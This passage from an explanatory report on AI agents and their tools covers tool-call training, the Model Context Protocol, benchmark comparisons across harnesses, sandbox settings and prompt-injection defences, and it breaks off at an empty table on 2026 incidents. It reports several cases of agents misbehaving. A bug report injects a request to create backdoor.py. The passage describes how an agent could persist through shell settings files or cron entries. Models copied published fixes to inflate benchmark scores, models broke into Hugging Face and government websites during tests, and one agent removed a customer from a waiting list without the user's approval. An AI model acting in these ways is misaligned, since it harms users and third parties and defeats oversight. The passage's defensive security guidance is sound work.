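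In the first approach, each example contains tool descriptions, a conversation and the correct call. Training raises the probability of the call's tokens, as it does for any other text. Only errors in the model's own turns count, so the user's messages stay in the context but the model isn't trained to write them. The same treatment makes sense for tool results, because they come from outside the model, and a model trained to write them might invent them.

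In the second approach, the model writes eight answers to each request and a program scores them. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{format} + 0.3 \times \text{tool name} + 0.5 \times \text{arguments}$$

A call in a valid format with the right name and half the credit for its arguments would get 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers in each group of eight more likely. The program also rewards the model for making no call when none of the tools fits.

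The smallest model wrote exactly the right calls for 66.0% of the requests in one test set before this extra training and 85.6% after learning from examples. Learning from examples gave the best results in 15 of 18 comparisons where the training and test data came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, trial and reward did better by less than a point on average. After training on a collection in which every request needed a call, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 46.1% to 42.4% on another collection in which most requests needed none, possibly because it had never seen an example where it should make no call.

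The scoring program only compared the model's text with the correct call, so a model could learn to call a tool that never ran or didn't even exist. A tool call is text that models have learned to write well, and a model trained this way may write one even when no program is there to carry it out.

Longer tasks can't be checked against a single correct answer, because many sequences of calls can lead to the same result. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the calls in software environments that they could reset. In some of these, a model first explored what it could achieve. Another step turned that outcome into a user's request, which a model then had to fulfil from the same starting point. The researchers kept a run only if it passed their checks. For tasks that change the environment, these included reaching the same final state as the exploring model. They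 collected 30,395 successful runs with 190,410 tool calls in this and similar ways. They also returned to a point in the middle of a run, let the model try different continuations, and trained it towards those that succeeded. A Qwen3 programming model with 30 billion parameters improved from 52.4 to 88.2 points on τ²-bench, a test of tool use over several steps.

### Kinds of tools

Two agents with the same model and loop can have very different abilities, depending on their tools. The table ranks common kinds of tools roughly by how much they let an agent do.

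| Kind of tool | Example | What the model chooses | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lookup | current time | whether to call it | nothing outside the returned value |
| Function with set arguments | adding an item to a shopping basket | the values | whatever the function's programmer allowed |
| File editing | changing a README | the file and its new content | files the tool's process may write |
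| Shell or code execution | Codex's shell tool | the entire command or program | anything the account may do |
| Browser or desktop control | clicking "buy now" in a shop | clicks and typed text | anything a person at that screen could do |

The boundaries between the rows aren't strict, because one free-text argument can let a function do much more than its description suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a sample function called `execute_sql`. It has two set arguments, a region and a query, so it seems to belong in the second row. But the query can be any command in the database language SQL, including one that deletes a table, if the database account permits it.

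An agent that can edit files may also be able to run code. Most shells read a settings file when they start and run the commands in it. If the agent can write to this file, it can add a command that will run the next time the user opens a terminal.

Browser control is last because the user is often logged in to email, a bank or an online shop, where a click can have effects beyond the laptop. It doesn't allow everything a shell does, though. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent that can only search a shop and click buttons on its pages, which lets it spend the user's money but not read files on their computer.

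The largest jump in the table is from set functions to code execution. A programmer writes each set function in advance, and the model only picks one and fills in the values, so an operator could read the code and list what might happen. With a shell, the model writes the operation, and one call can rename 10,000 files or start a program the model just wrote.

A shell makes the other tools on the list much less important for judging an agent's reach. If an operator removes an agent's tool for deleting files but leaves its shell, the agent can still delete files with the standard `rm` command or a two-line Python program. If an agent has a shell and network access, adding a weather forecast tool is only a convenience, because the agent could already fetch a forecast from a public website. It could also use that access to upload a private file, such as a tax return. The limits on such an agent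 come from the account it runs under and any sandbox and approval settings.

### Tools from other programs: the Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write a separate connector for every pair of an AI program and an outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for these connections. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format, often a small one on the user's laptop. A server can also provide data and reusable prompts, according to AAIF, a Linux Foundation body that supports open standards for agents. The harness starts a local server as a new process and exchanges messages with it directly. Other servers run on a company's machines, and the harness reaches them over the internet.

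The harness first sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives a description of each tool, which it puts in the prompt. If the model then writes a call to, say, `get_weather` with the location New York, the harness sends a `tools/call` request with that name and location. The server runs its own code and returns text, such as a temperature of 72°F. The model has no connection to the server. If it writes the name of a tool that doesn't exist, the server can only return an error.

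In the July 2026 version of the protocol, the server keeps no record of a session between requests. A shopping server that needs to remember a basket returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to repeat in later calls. The server stores the basket, but the identifier that links the calls is in the model's context. The announcement of this version reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software packages (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the number of people using them is certainly much smaller.

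A local server normally runs with the user's privileges. The Model Context Protocol guide to connecting a file server to Claude's desktop app warns that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". The user starts this server with a list of folders it may touch, but the server's own code enforces that limit, not the operating system. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and MCP servers have to provide their own protection. So in deployment C, a model whose shell commands can't write outside the project folder might still do so through a file server that the user added.

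Installing a server carries a risk that has nothing to do with the model. The user, or an app acting on the user's click, runs a start command, and that command can contain anything. One example command in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) downloads a package and also sends the user's private login key to a stranger's website. The document therefore requires apps with one-click installation to show the complete command and get the user's approval before running it. Like the person with the `find` command, the user is then approving a command they may not understand.

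The protocol also says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, that word marks strong advice that developers are free not to follow. Servers can attach labels that describe how a tool behaves, but the harness must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the author of a harmful tool could label it harmless.

With a remote server, the code runs on the company's machine and can't access the laptop's files unless the harness sends them. The risk is instead to the user's account with that company. An agent connected to an online calendar can change whatever the user allowed when connecting it, regardless of which laptop it runs on or how it is sandboxed there.

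### What else the loop adds

The loop also gives the model the results of its actions. If a model tries to book a flight for a date that has passed, the MCP specification suggests returning an error that gives the reason and the current date, so that the model can correct the call. Veedrac's script, at least in its first version, instead runs each program and moves on to the next idea without passing the output back to the model.

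The same channel also carries text from strangers. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes bugs from a public list of reports. In one report, the writer describes a real security problem and then asks the reader to also create a file called `backdoor.py`. The model's next response begins with a call to create that file. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike the flaws in parsers and file loaders, it needs no programming mistake, since the harness passed on the report and ran the resulting call as designed. The report's writer has no account on the laptop, but the command runs under the user's account.

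Every result makes the prompt longer. If the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, the harness sends a total of 1,725,000 tokens over 50 requests, although the last prompt has only 59,000. The key-value cache saves the server most of the repeated computation, because each prompt begins with all of the previous one. But a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may lose details.

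Agents get around this by writing to files. A coding agent can keep a list of finished steps in the project folder and read it again after the conversation has been shortened, or in a new conversation. Codex also collects standing instructions from several sources and puts them at the start of the prompt. If the agent can write to one of those sources, what it writes becomes part of its instructions in later conversations. The user can open and correct such a file if they know it exists.

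Some agents also save procedures for reuse. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) describes Hermes Agent, an open-source program from Nous Research that writes a "skill" after a difficult task and revises the skill when it later falls short. Hermes Agent can also search its past conversations. Cao works for an investment company and is enthusiastic about agents. His main evidence for Hermes Agent is its popularity, with more than 179,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which doesn't establish how much the saved skills improve its work.

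A schedule lets an agent work while the user is away. The model can't start itself, so another program has to send it a request. On Linux and macOS, `cron` can do this because it starts programs at fixed times. A user could have it start a coding agent at seven every morning with the instruction to check whether the project's tests still pass. An agent with a shell could add an entry like this itself if its sandbox allowed it, and the entry would remain after the conversation ended. The scheduled program would normally run under the same account. The user can check for such entries with `crontab -l`, which lists those of the current user.

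An agent can also start copies of itself, usually called subagents. The harness opens a new conversation with the same model, gives it part of the job and returns its final message to the first conversation as a tool result. This doesn't copy the weights. In deployment C, the provider's servers use the same weights for both conversations. On a home computer, all the conversations share one copy of the weights, but each extra one needs memory for its own key-value cache.

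Subagents save space in the main conversation, because one of them can read 50 files and report back in a paragraph. They can also work at the same time, which makes them harder to supervise. Ten subagents that each request a command every few seconds produce far more commands than a person can read before approving them. Those commands run with the user's permissions unless the harness gives the subagents fewer tools or a stricter sandbox. If a subagent reads a bug report that contains malicious instructions, it can repeat them in its summary, which the main conversation receives as a tool result.

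## Measuring what tools add to a model

The same weights can score very differently depending on the software around them. To measure that software's effect, testers run the same weights with different software on the same tasks. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a published set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Other settings have to match too, such as how much text the model may write before it answers. If the version with tools is allowed to write more, some of its lead may come from the extra writing.

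Testers use this method for two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One compares a model with tools to the same model without any. The other compares two harnesses that both supply tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. A small difference between two harnesses doesn't mean that tools matter little, because the model has tools in both.

### The same model with and without tools

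Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, meant to be hard even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick web search. Some developers report two scores on it, one from reasoning alone and one with tools such as web search and code execution. The last row of the table uses ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
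|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | ArXivMath | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 |

These are the developers' own results, published in the documents that accompany a new model, often called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the ArXivMath scores. The other scores come from pages that copy figures from the developers' documents. *Humanity's Last Exam* gives those for Claude Mythos Preview, a reader's list in the Hacker News thread *System Card* gives those for Claude Mythos 5, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives those for DeepSeek's model.

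DeepSeek's model gained the most. It was 14.1 points behind Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 4.7 behind with them. One likely reason is that a web search can supply facts that the weights don't contain, which helps more when a model has more gaps to fill. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's card doesn't describe the tools. In its run with tools, Mythos Preview could also shorten its context every 50,000 tokens and continue to a total of 3 million, so some of its gain may come from working longer. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 more consistently, with a limit of a million tokens and no context shortening, both with and without tools.

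Web search also lets a model find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and uses another Claude model to check every transcript for signs of looked-up answers. Those answers count as wrong. After an improved check found three more cases for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

The half-point gain on ArXivMath is almost certainly noise, since it amounts to one of Claude Opus 5's 196 attempts (49 problems, four attempts each). The problem statements already contain what the model needs, and a score of 91% leaves little room for improvement. Anthropic also gave the model the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with no tools and no harness. Human experts graded one solution to each problem and gave them 42 out of 42 points.

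Repairing software is a better example of work where tools help. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives a model a real bug report and the code of the project it concerns, then runs the project's tests on the result. In the original experiments, a search program picked files that seemed relevant to the report and pasted them into the prompt. The model then wrote its changes in one go, without being able to open another file or run the code. In 2024, a harness called SWE-agent gave models commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and returned the result of each command. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of the tasks. The best earlier retrieval-based system, which used a different model, had solved 3.8%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents, credits SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that redesigning this interface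 can raise the same model's scores.

Those scores are now out of date. Claude Opus 5 solves 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified, 500 of the benchmark's tasks that engineers checked by hand.

### Tasks that need an environment

Some tests only work when the model has tools. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where testers can see how far an attacker gets from one machine to the next. Without tools, a model could describe an attack, and an expert could grade the description, but the model could not act on the network. Any model would therefore score zero, including one that could take over the whole range if it had a shell.

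ProgramBench, a less alarming example, gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, and must run the original to learn what it does in cases the documentation leaves out. Claude Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session and 93% after five. Each session started with a fresh context, so later sessions could improve on earlier work only because a tool had saved the code to disk.

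### Swapping one harness for another

The effect of the choice of harness is more disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), argues that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. Its best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. According to a public leaderboard, the model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the SEAL harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

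They also cite larger gaps. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. They conclude that nobody should compare two models' scores without knowing which harness each one used.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the harness affects the score more than rerunning the same harness does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, divided into the 45 hardest and 447 others.

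On the 45 hard tasks, running the same model in the same harness a second time changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks (the median over all such pairs). Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was best across the seven models. On the larger set, which only four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points at 90% confidence. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points.

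This is surprising because Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But mini-SWE-agent's shell can already do most of what Claude Code's extra tools do. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools and, separately, without its shell. Neither change moved Claude Opus 5's result on the hard tasks by more than one task.

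There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses. The cause seems to be a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and all but one of them failed. Raising the limit helped, but not by enough to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was ahead of mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, but on the larger set the two were less than 2 points apart.

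The choice of harness often had a clearer effect on cost. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, while with Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%.

### What 0.3% of the variance means

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide a second check in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of SWE-bench Pro. They repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions, and ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the remaining 642. They then estimated how much each possible source contributed to the variation in the results, counting each attempt as solved or failed.

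| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, mainly chance differences between attempts | 65.0% |

This measure makes any difference in average scores look small, so the harness's small share doesn't mean its effect is negligible. Suppose one harness solves 90% of the tasks and another 95%. Together they average 92.5%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.925 × 0.075, or about 0.069. Each harness is 0.025 from the average, so the variance between harnesses is 0.025², or 0.000625. The five-point gap, which many buyers would care about, accounts for only 0.9% of the total variance. The model's share is small for the same reason, although it is still about nine times the harness's.

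The plain scores are easier to interpret. GLM-5.3 varied by 0.9 points across the three harnesses and Kimi K3 by 1.7. The weakest model, Inkling, varied by 7.5, from 84.1% in a harness called Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fit that description. Kimi K3 was ahead in two of the harnesses and GLM-5.3 in the third, always by less than 2 points. The ranking changed with the harness, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both models also solve about 96% of the tasks, so a better harness could not raise their scores much.

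### How single runs and poor connections inflate differences

Many published comparisons run each harness once, even though an agent's score changes from one run to the next. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. The gap due to chance is larger when comparing the best and worst of several harnesses. If five harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 3.5 points on average.

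One of Liu and Han's comparisons would have misled them if they had run it only once. When they first tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the best and worst harnesses scored only 0.2 points apart. When they repeated the test, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

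Small task sets make it hard to detect even large differences. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks typically have different outcomes on six of them. If the harnesses are equally good, each of those six tasks is equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same harness about 3% of the time. So even a 13-point lead, with every disagreement on one side, would barely count as evidence. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be detected four times out of five.

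A harness also needs an adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54.3-point difference is about twice the 27.4-point spread among the five harnesses in the study, so a low score may reflect an incomplete adapter rather than a poor harness.

Internet access can also raise scores substantially, because the tasks in many benchmarks come from open-source projects whose fixes are public. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 tasks it had solved. After they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of them, a loss of 114 tasks, or about 16% of the original benchmark.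 If one harness offers web search and the other doesn't, this alone could produce a gap larger than the 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Where the harness matters more

Noise and bad adapters probably don't explain all the large gaps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with ten models on three kinds of programming work. On bug repair, an elaborate harness mainly helped weaker models. Public leaderboard results that they analysed show the same trend, with the OpenHands harness 13.6 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points ahead when both used a stronger model. On open-ended work, such as rebuilding a whole program, stronger models gained more from an elaborate harness.

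Adding parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time showed which ones helped on ProgramBench. Dedicated file tools and subagents designed for this kind of task improved the score most reliably. General-purpose subagents and automatic shortening of the context sometimes lowered it. With all the parts combined, Qwen3.7-Max gained 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 6.2.

Very small models, which fit on a cheap graphics card, depend heavily on the harness. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses on 18 tasks that each required the agent to produce files. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent left none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, with no sign of an error. These empty runs made up 69% of the runs in mini-SWE-agent and 6% of those in Mingbird, a harness that Wang and Huang wrote for small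 models. Their interest in Mingbird doing well is a reason for caution, but an automatic checker assessed the tasks by looking only at the files.

Tools can lower a small model's score. Wang and Huang cite a study in which models with 2 to 3 billion parameters sometimes did worse with a minimal shell than with a plain prompt. A model that can't reliably write a valid command may use up its whole allowance on errors, whereas with a plain prompt it would at least have given an answer.

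### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent gap between two harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of short turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

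The harnesses differ in what the model receives from its earlier turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Codex similarly sends encrypted reasoning back to OpenAI's servers.

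| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so they aren't strictly comparable. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Rerun noise is only a few points, too little to explain such a large gap at every setting. The Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at about $17,300 for the maximum-effort run compared with $26,100 for the other harness.

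This seems to conflict with the small differences that Liu and Han found, but their three harnesses all keep the recent conversation in some form. The Standard harness makes the model decide at each point what it will need later, before it has worked out all the rules of the game. If it leaves out a detail it later needs, it may have to rediscover it. A harness probably matters most when it withholds information the task depends on.

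ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize will now publish both scores, clearly labelled. It calls the results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure.

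In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize describes the results of this test as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who tested the games had no such tools.

### Reading a score

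A score measures a model in a particular harness and at a particular effort setting. Dan and colleagues report their results this way, for example "Opus 5 (xhigh)" in Claude Code. Someone choosing a coding agent should also check the number of runs and whether the agent had internet access. If two options score within a few points of each other, it makes more sense to try both on one's own tasks, at least twice each, and compare the bills.

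For anyone worried about what a model could do, a test without tools doesn't set an upper limit on what the same weights can do with them. Suppose the model in deployment A, the local chat model, writes a working version of some difficult script only 20% of the time. In deployment C, a coding agent can run the script, read the error and try again. If the attempts were independent and the agent could tell when one had worked, ten attempts would succeed with probability

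$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail every time for the same reason. If it has web access, though, it may be able to look up the missing knowledge.

Even a test with tools can underestimate what a model can do, because a better harness may appear later. Before September, a tester with only the Standard harness could reasonably have believed that Astra was far from solving ARC-AGI-3. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should use the strongest harness they can find and treat the best result as a minimum.

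Benchmarks also mostly measure whether an agent finishes its task, which is a poor guide to the damage it could do along the way. A weak model with a shell can delete a folder, just as a strong one can.

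## Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent can do whatever its tools' privileges allow, so limiting it is mostly ordinary computer security. Administrators have used accounts, folder permissions and firewalls to restrict untrusted programs for decades, and the same controls work on commands written by a model. The main difference is that nobody can inspect an agent's commands before the task starts, because the model writes them as it works.

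Codex puts a description of its sandbox in the prompt. According to Bolin, it covers file and network permissions, the folders Codex may write to, and when to ask the user before running a command. If the user changes these settings during a conversation, Codex adds a new message. The description helps the model avoid trying commands that will fail, but the operating system blocks them whatever the prompt contains. Other limits exist only as text. If a user writes "don't touch my Documents folder" and changes no setting, the folder is safe only as long as the model follows the instruction.

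### The settings and their costs

The user account an agent runs under sets the outer limit on what its tools can do. This can be an administrator's account, the user's everyday account or a separate one. On a family computer, an agent that Anna starts from her own account can open her tax return, but an agent with a separate account normally can't if her folder is private. A separate account is less convenient, because it owns the files the agent creates, and Anna may need to change their permissions before she can edit them. Administrator rights are rarely worth granting, because an agent that has them can undo most of the other settings that restrict it.

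Limiting the folders an agent can write to protects files elsewhere from changes. A coding agent usually needs to write only to one project folder and a place for temporary files. A list this short makes some installations fail, because many package managers (programs that download and install software) keep files in the user's home folder. Files outside the list can still be changed indirectly, because the project folder often contains scripts that the user runs later. If the agent edits a test script inside its sandbox and the user runs that script in an ordinary terminal, the agent's edits run with the user's full privileges. Running the tests inside the same sandbox avoids this. Keeping a copy of the project where the agent can't write lets the user recover from bad edits and deletions.

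Network settings range from no connections, through a list of permitted addresses, to the whole internet. Cutting off the network stops an agent's commands from uploading private files or contacting other people's computers, but also from downloading packages or documentation. A list can allow those downloads, but each address on it needs some thought, because a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads. Many organisations list a go-between server that fetches packages on the agent's behalf, though a flaw in that server can let the agent reach the rest of the internet. The network setting may not cover tools that run elsewhere. In Bolin's sample tool list, OpenAI's web search has its own field for external access, separate from the shell's network permission.

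Stored passwords and keys extend an agent's reach to other machines. Developers often keep login keys in their home folder or in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. An agent that can read such a key and use the network can act as the user on a code-sharing site or a rented server, even if it can't change anything on the laptop. The safest choice is to give the agent no keys and let the user publish the finished work. If the agent must publish, the user can create a key that works for only one project and expires after a day. Any key the agent has displayed needs replacing, because the harness will have sent it to the model's provider with the rest of the context.

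A container or a virtual machine applies several of these limits at once. A container is a group of processes with their own view of the files and network. It starts in about a second and uses little memory, but its processes share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let one of them out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it is harder to escape from, but it takes more memory and more time to set up. Codex's sandbox for shell commands is lighter than either because it only adds restrictions to processes on the user's own system. Containers and virtual machines both protect much less if the user connects the whole home folder to them, which is tempting because it makes everything work. A rented machine that holds only the project and is deleted afterwards avoids this problem.

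Approval settings determine which actions wait for a person. If an agent runs 300 commands in a day, approving each one in ten seconds takes 50 minutes, and most people would stop reading them long before the end. It is better to let ordinary commands run inside a sandbox and require approval for those that reach outside it or can't be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment or publishing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

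Logs record commands, their output and network connections. They don't stop the agent from doing anything, but without them a user may never find out what happened. Reading them takes a lot of time, so an operator needs automatic alerts for the entries that matter, such as a connection to an unknown address. The operator also has to store the logs where the agent can't edit them.

Each setting has a harmless test. The user should ask the agent to run it, because a command typed into the user's own terminal runs outside the sandbox. The user should then check the output that the harness displays, because the model's summary could be wrong.

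| Setting | What to ask the agent to do | Sign that the setting is too wide |
|---|---|---|
| User account | run `whoami` | it prints the user's own name or an administrator's |
| Writable folders | run `touch ~/agent-test.txt` | the file appears in the home folder |
| Network addresses | run `curl -I https://example.com` | the site answers |
| Passwords and keys | list the names of the environment variables, without their values | names ending in TOKEN, KEY or PASSWORD |
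| Container or virtual machine | list the files in the home folder | personal files appear |
| Approvals | create an empty file in Downloads | the file appears without a question |
| Logs | change a line in the log | the change succeeds |

An overly narrow setting is easier to notice than an overly broad one because the agent's work fails with errors such as "permission denied". People often mistakenly respond by granting full access when access to one more folder or address would have been enough.

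### The same model under three settings

Suppose the user of deployment C, the coding agent on a laptop, asks it to remove old files, and the model mistakenly writes a command that deletes the Documents folder. If the agent has read-only access or can write only in the project folder, the operating system blocks the command, and the harness returns the error to the model. If the agent has full account access, the same command deletes the folder.

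The table covers other actions the model might request. The read-only setting also blocks network access for shell commands. Full access lets the agent act under the user's everyday account, with no sandbox and no approvals.

| Action | Read only | Write in one folder, no network | Full account access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | yes | yes | yes |
| Read a tax return in Documents | yes, unless the sandbox also limits reading | yes, unless the sandbox also limits reading | yes |
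| Rewrite the project's README | no | yes | yes |
| Delete the project's files | no | yes | yes |
| Add a command that runs when a terminal opens | no | no | yes |
| Upload a file from the shell | no | no | yes |
| Publish code with a saved key | no | no | yes |
| Open another person's private folder | no | no | no |
| Change an online calendar through a connected server | yes | yes | yes |

In the tax return row, the provider still receives whatever the agent reads, even though access is read only, because the contents go out with the next request. The network setting doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the shell's commands and the harness needs its own connection to reach the model. A user who doesn't want the provider to receive a file has to keep the agent from reading it.

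The calendar row is the same in every column because, as Bolin notes, Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool. Switching Codex to read-only mode doesn't restrict the connected servers, so each one needs the same checks as the agent: which account it runs under, which folders it can change, and which keys it holds. Removing servers a task doesn't need takes less effort than securing them.

For most programming, a sensible starting point is to let the agent write only in one folder, with no network access. The agent can still edit files and run tests, and the worst it can do directly on the laptop is ruin a project that the user can restore from a copy.

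### Prompt injection

The settings have to limit the agent even when the user's instructions are harmless, because the model may treat text it reads, such as a stranger's bug report, as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues distinguish it from a jailbreak, which tries to undermine the model's safety training, and from false information that leaves the agent's task unchanged.

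The attack works because instructions and data reach the network in the same form. If p is the user's prompt and d is the bug report, the harness joins them into one text, p‖d, and the model continues it. Developers label the parts. OpenAI's interface, for example, gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight its content should have. Training can make a model more likely to respect such labels, but the result is still a matter of probability. If each of 1,000 differently worded attacks had a 0.1% chance of success, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of

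$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A language model reads commands and strangers' text in a single context, so developers can't separate the two the way websites separate database commands from user input.

The harm depends on the agent's privileges. In deployment A, the local chat model, the bug report that asks for a file called `backdoor.py` can only lead to an odd answer. In deployment C, the model can respond with a tool call, and the harness creates the file with the user's privileges. If the agent has read-only access, the call fails, although the model might still give the user a misleading summary of the report.

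Jacob and colleagues describe two common defences, filtering out suspicious text with a small classifier and giving the model itself extra training. Both reduce the risk without removing it, and both often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt to them. A stronger approach is privilege separation, which operating systems use to keep the part of a program that handles strangers' input away from the part with access. In an agent, one model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, while another has the tools and never receives the text. The model without tools is in much the same position as deployment A, so an attack on it can only produce a bad answer.

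Strict separation makes some tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't fix a bug without information from the bug report. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the reading model pass on numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. In their shopping agent, the reading model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. An instruction hidden in a review could change those scores, but numbers can't contain an order to buy something else. With 20 reviews, changing one score from 0 to 10 moves the average by half a point.

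In three test cases (shopping, scheduling and bug fixing), this method reduced the success rate of injections to zero. The agents were simplified to test the security problem, and dishonest reviews could still influence a purchase. Someone using a ready-made coding agent usually can't redesign it this way, but they can apply the same idea through its settings. For example, an agent that reads bug reports from strangers doesn't need access to private documents, and it shouldn't be able to publish anything without approval.

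### Three incidents from 2026

In several serious cases in 2026, agents went beyond their limits without any stranger's instructions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. This disclosure prompted Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government websites in June, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

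| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
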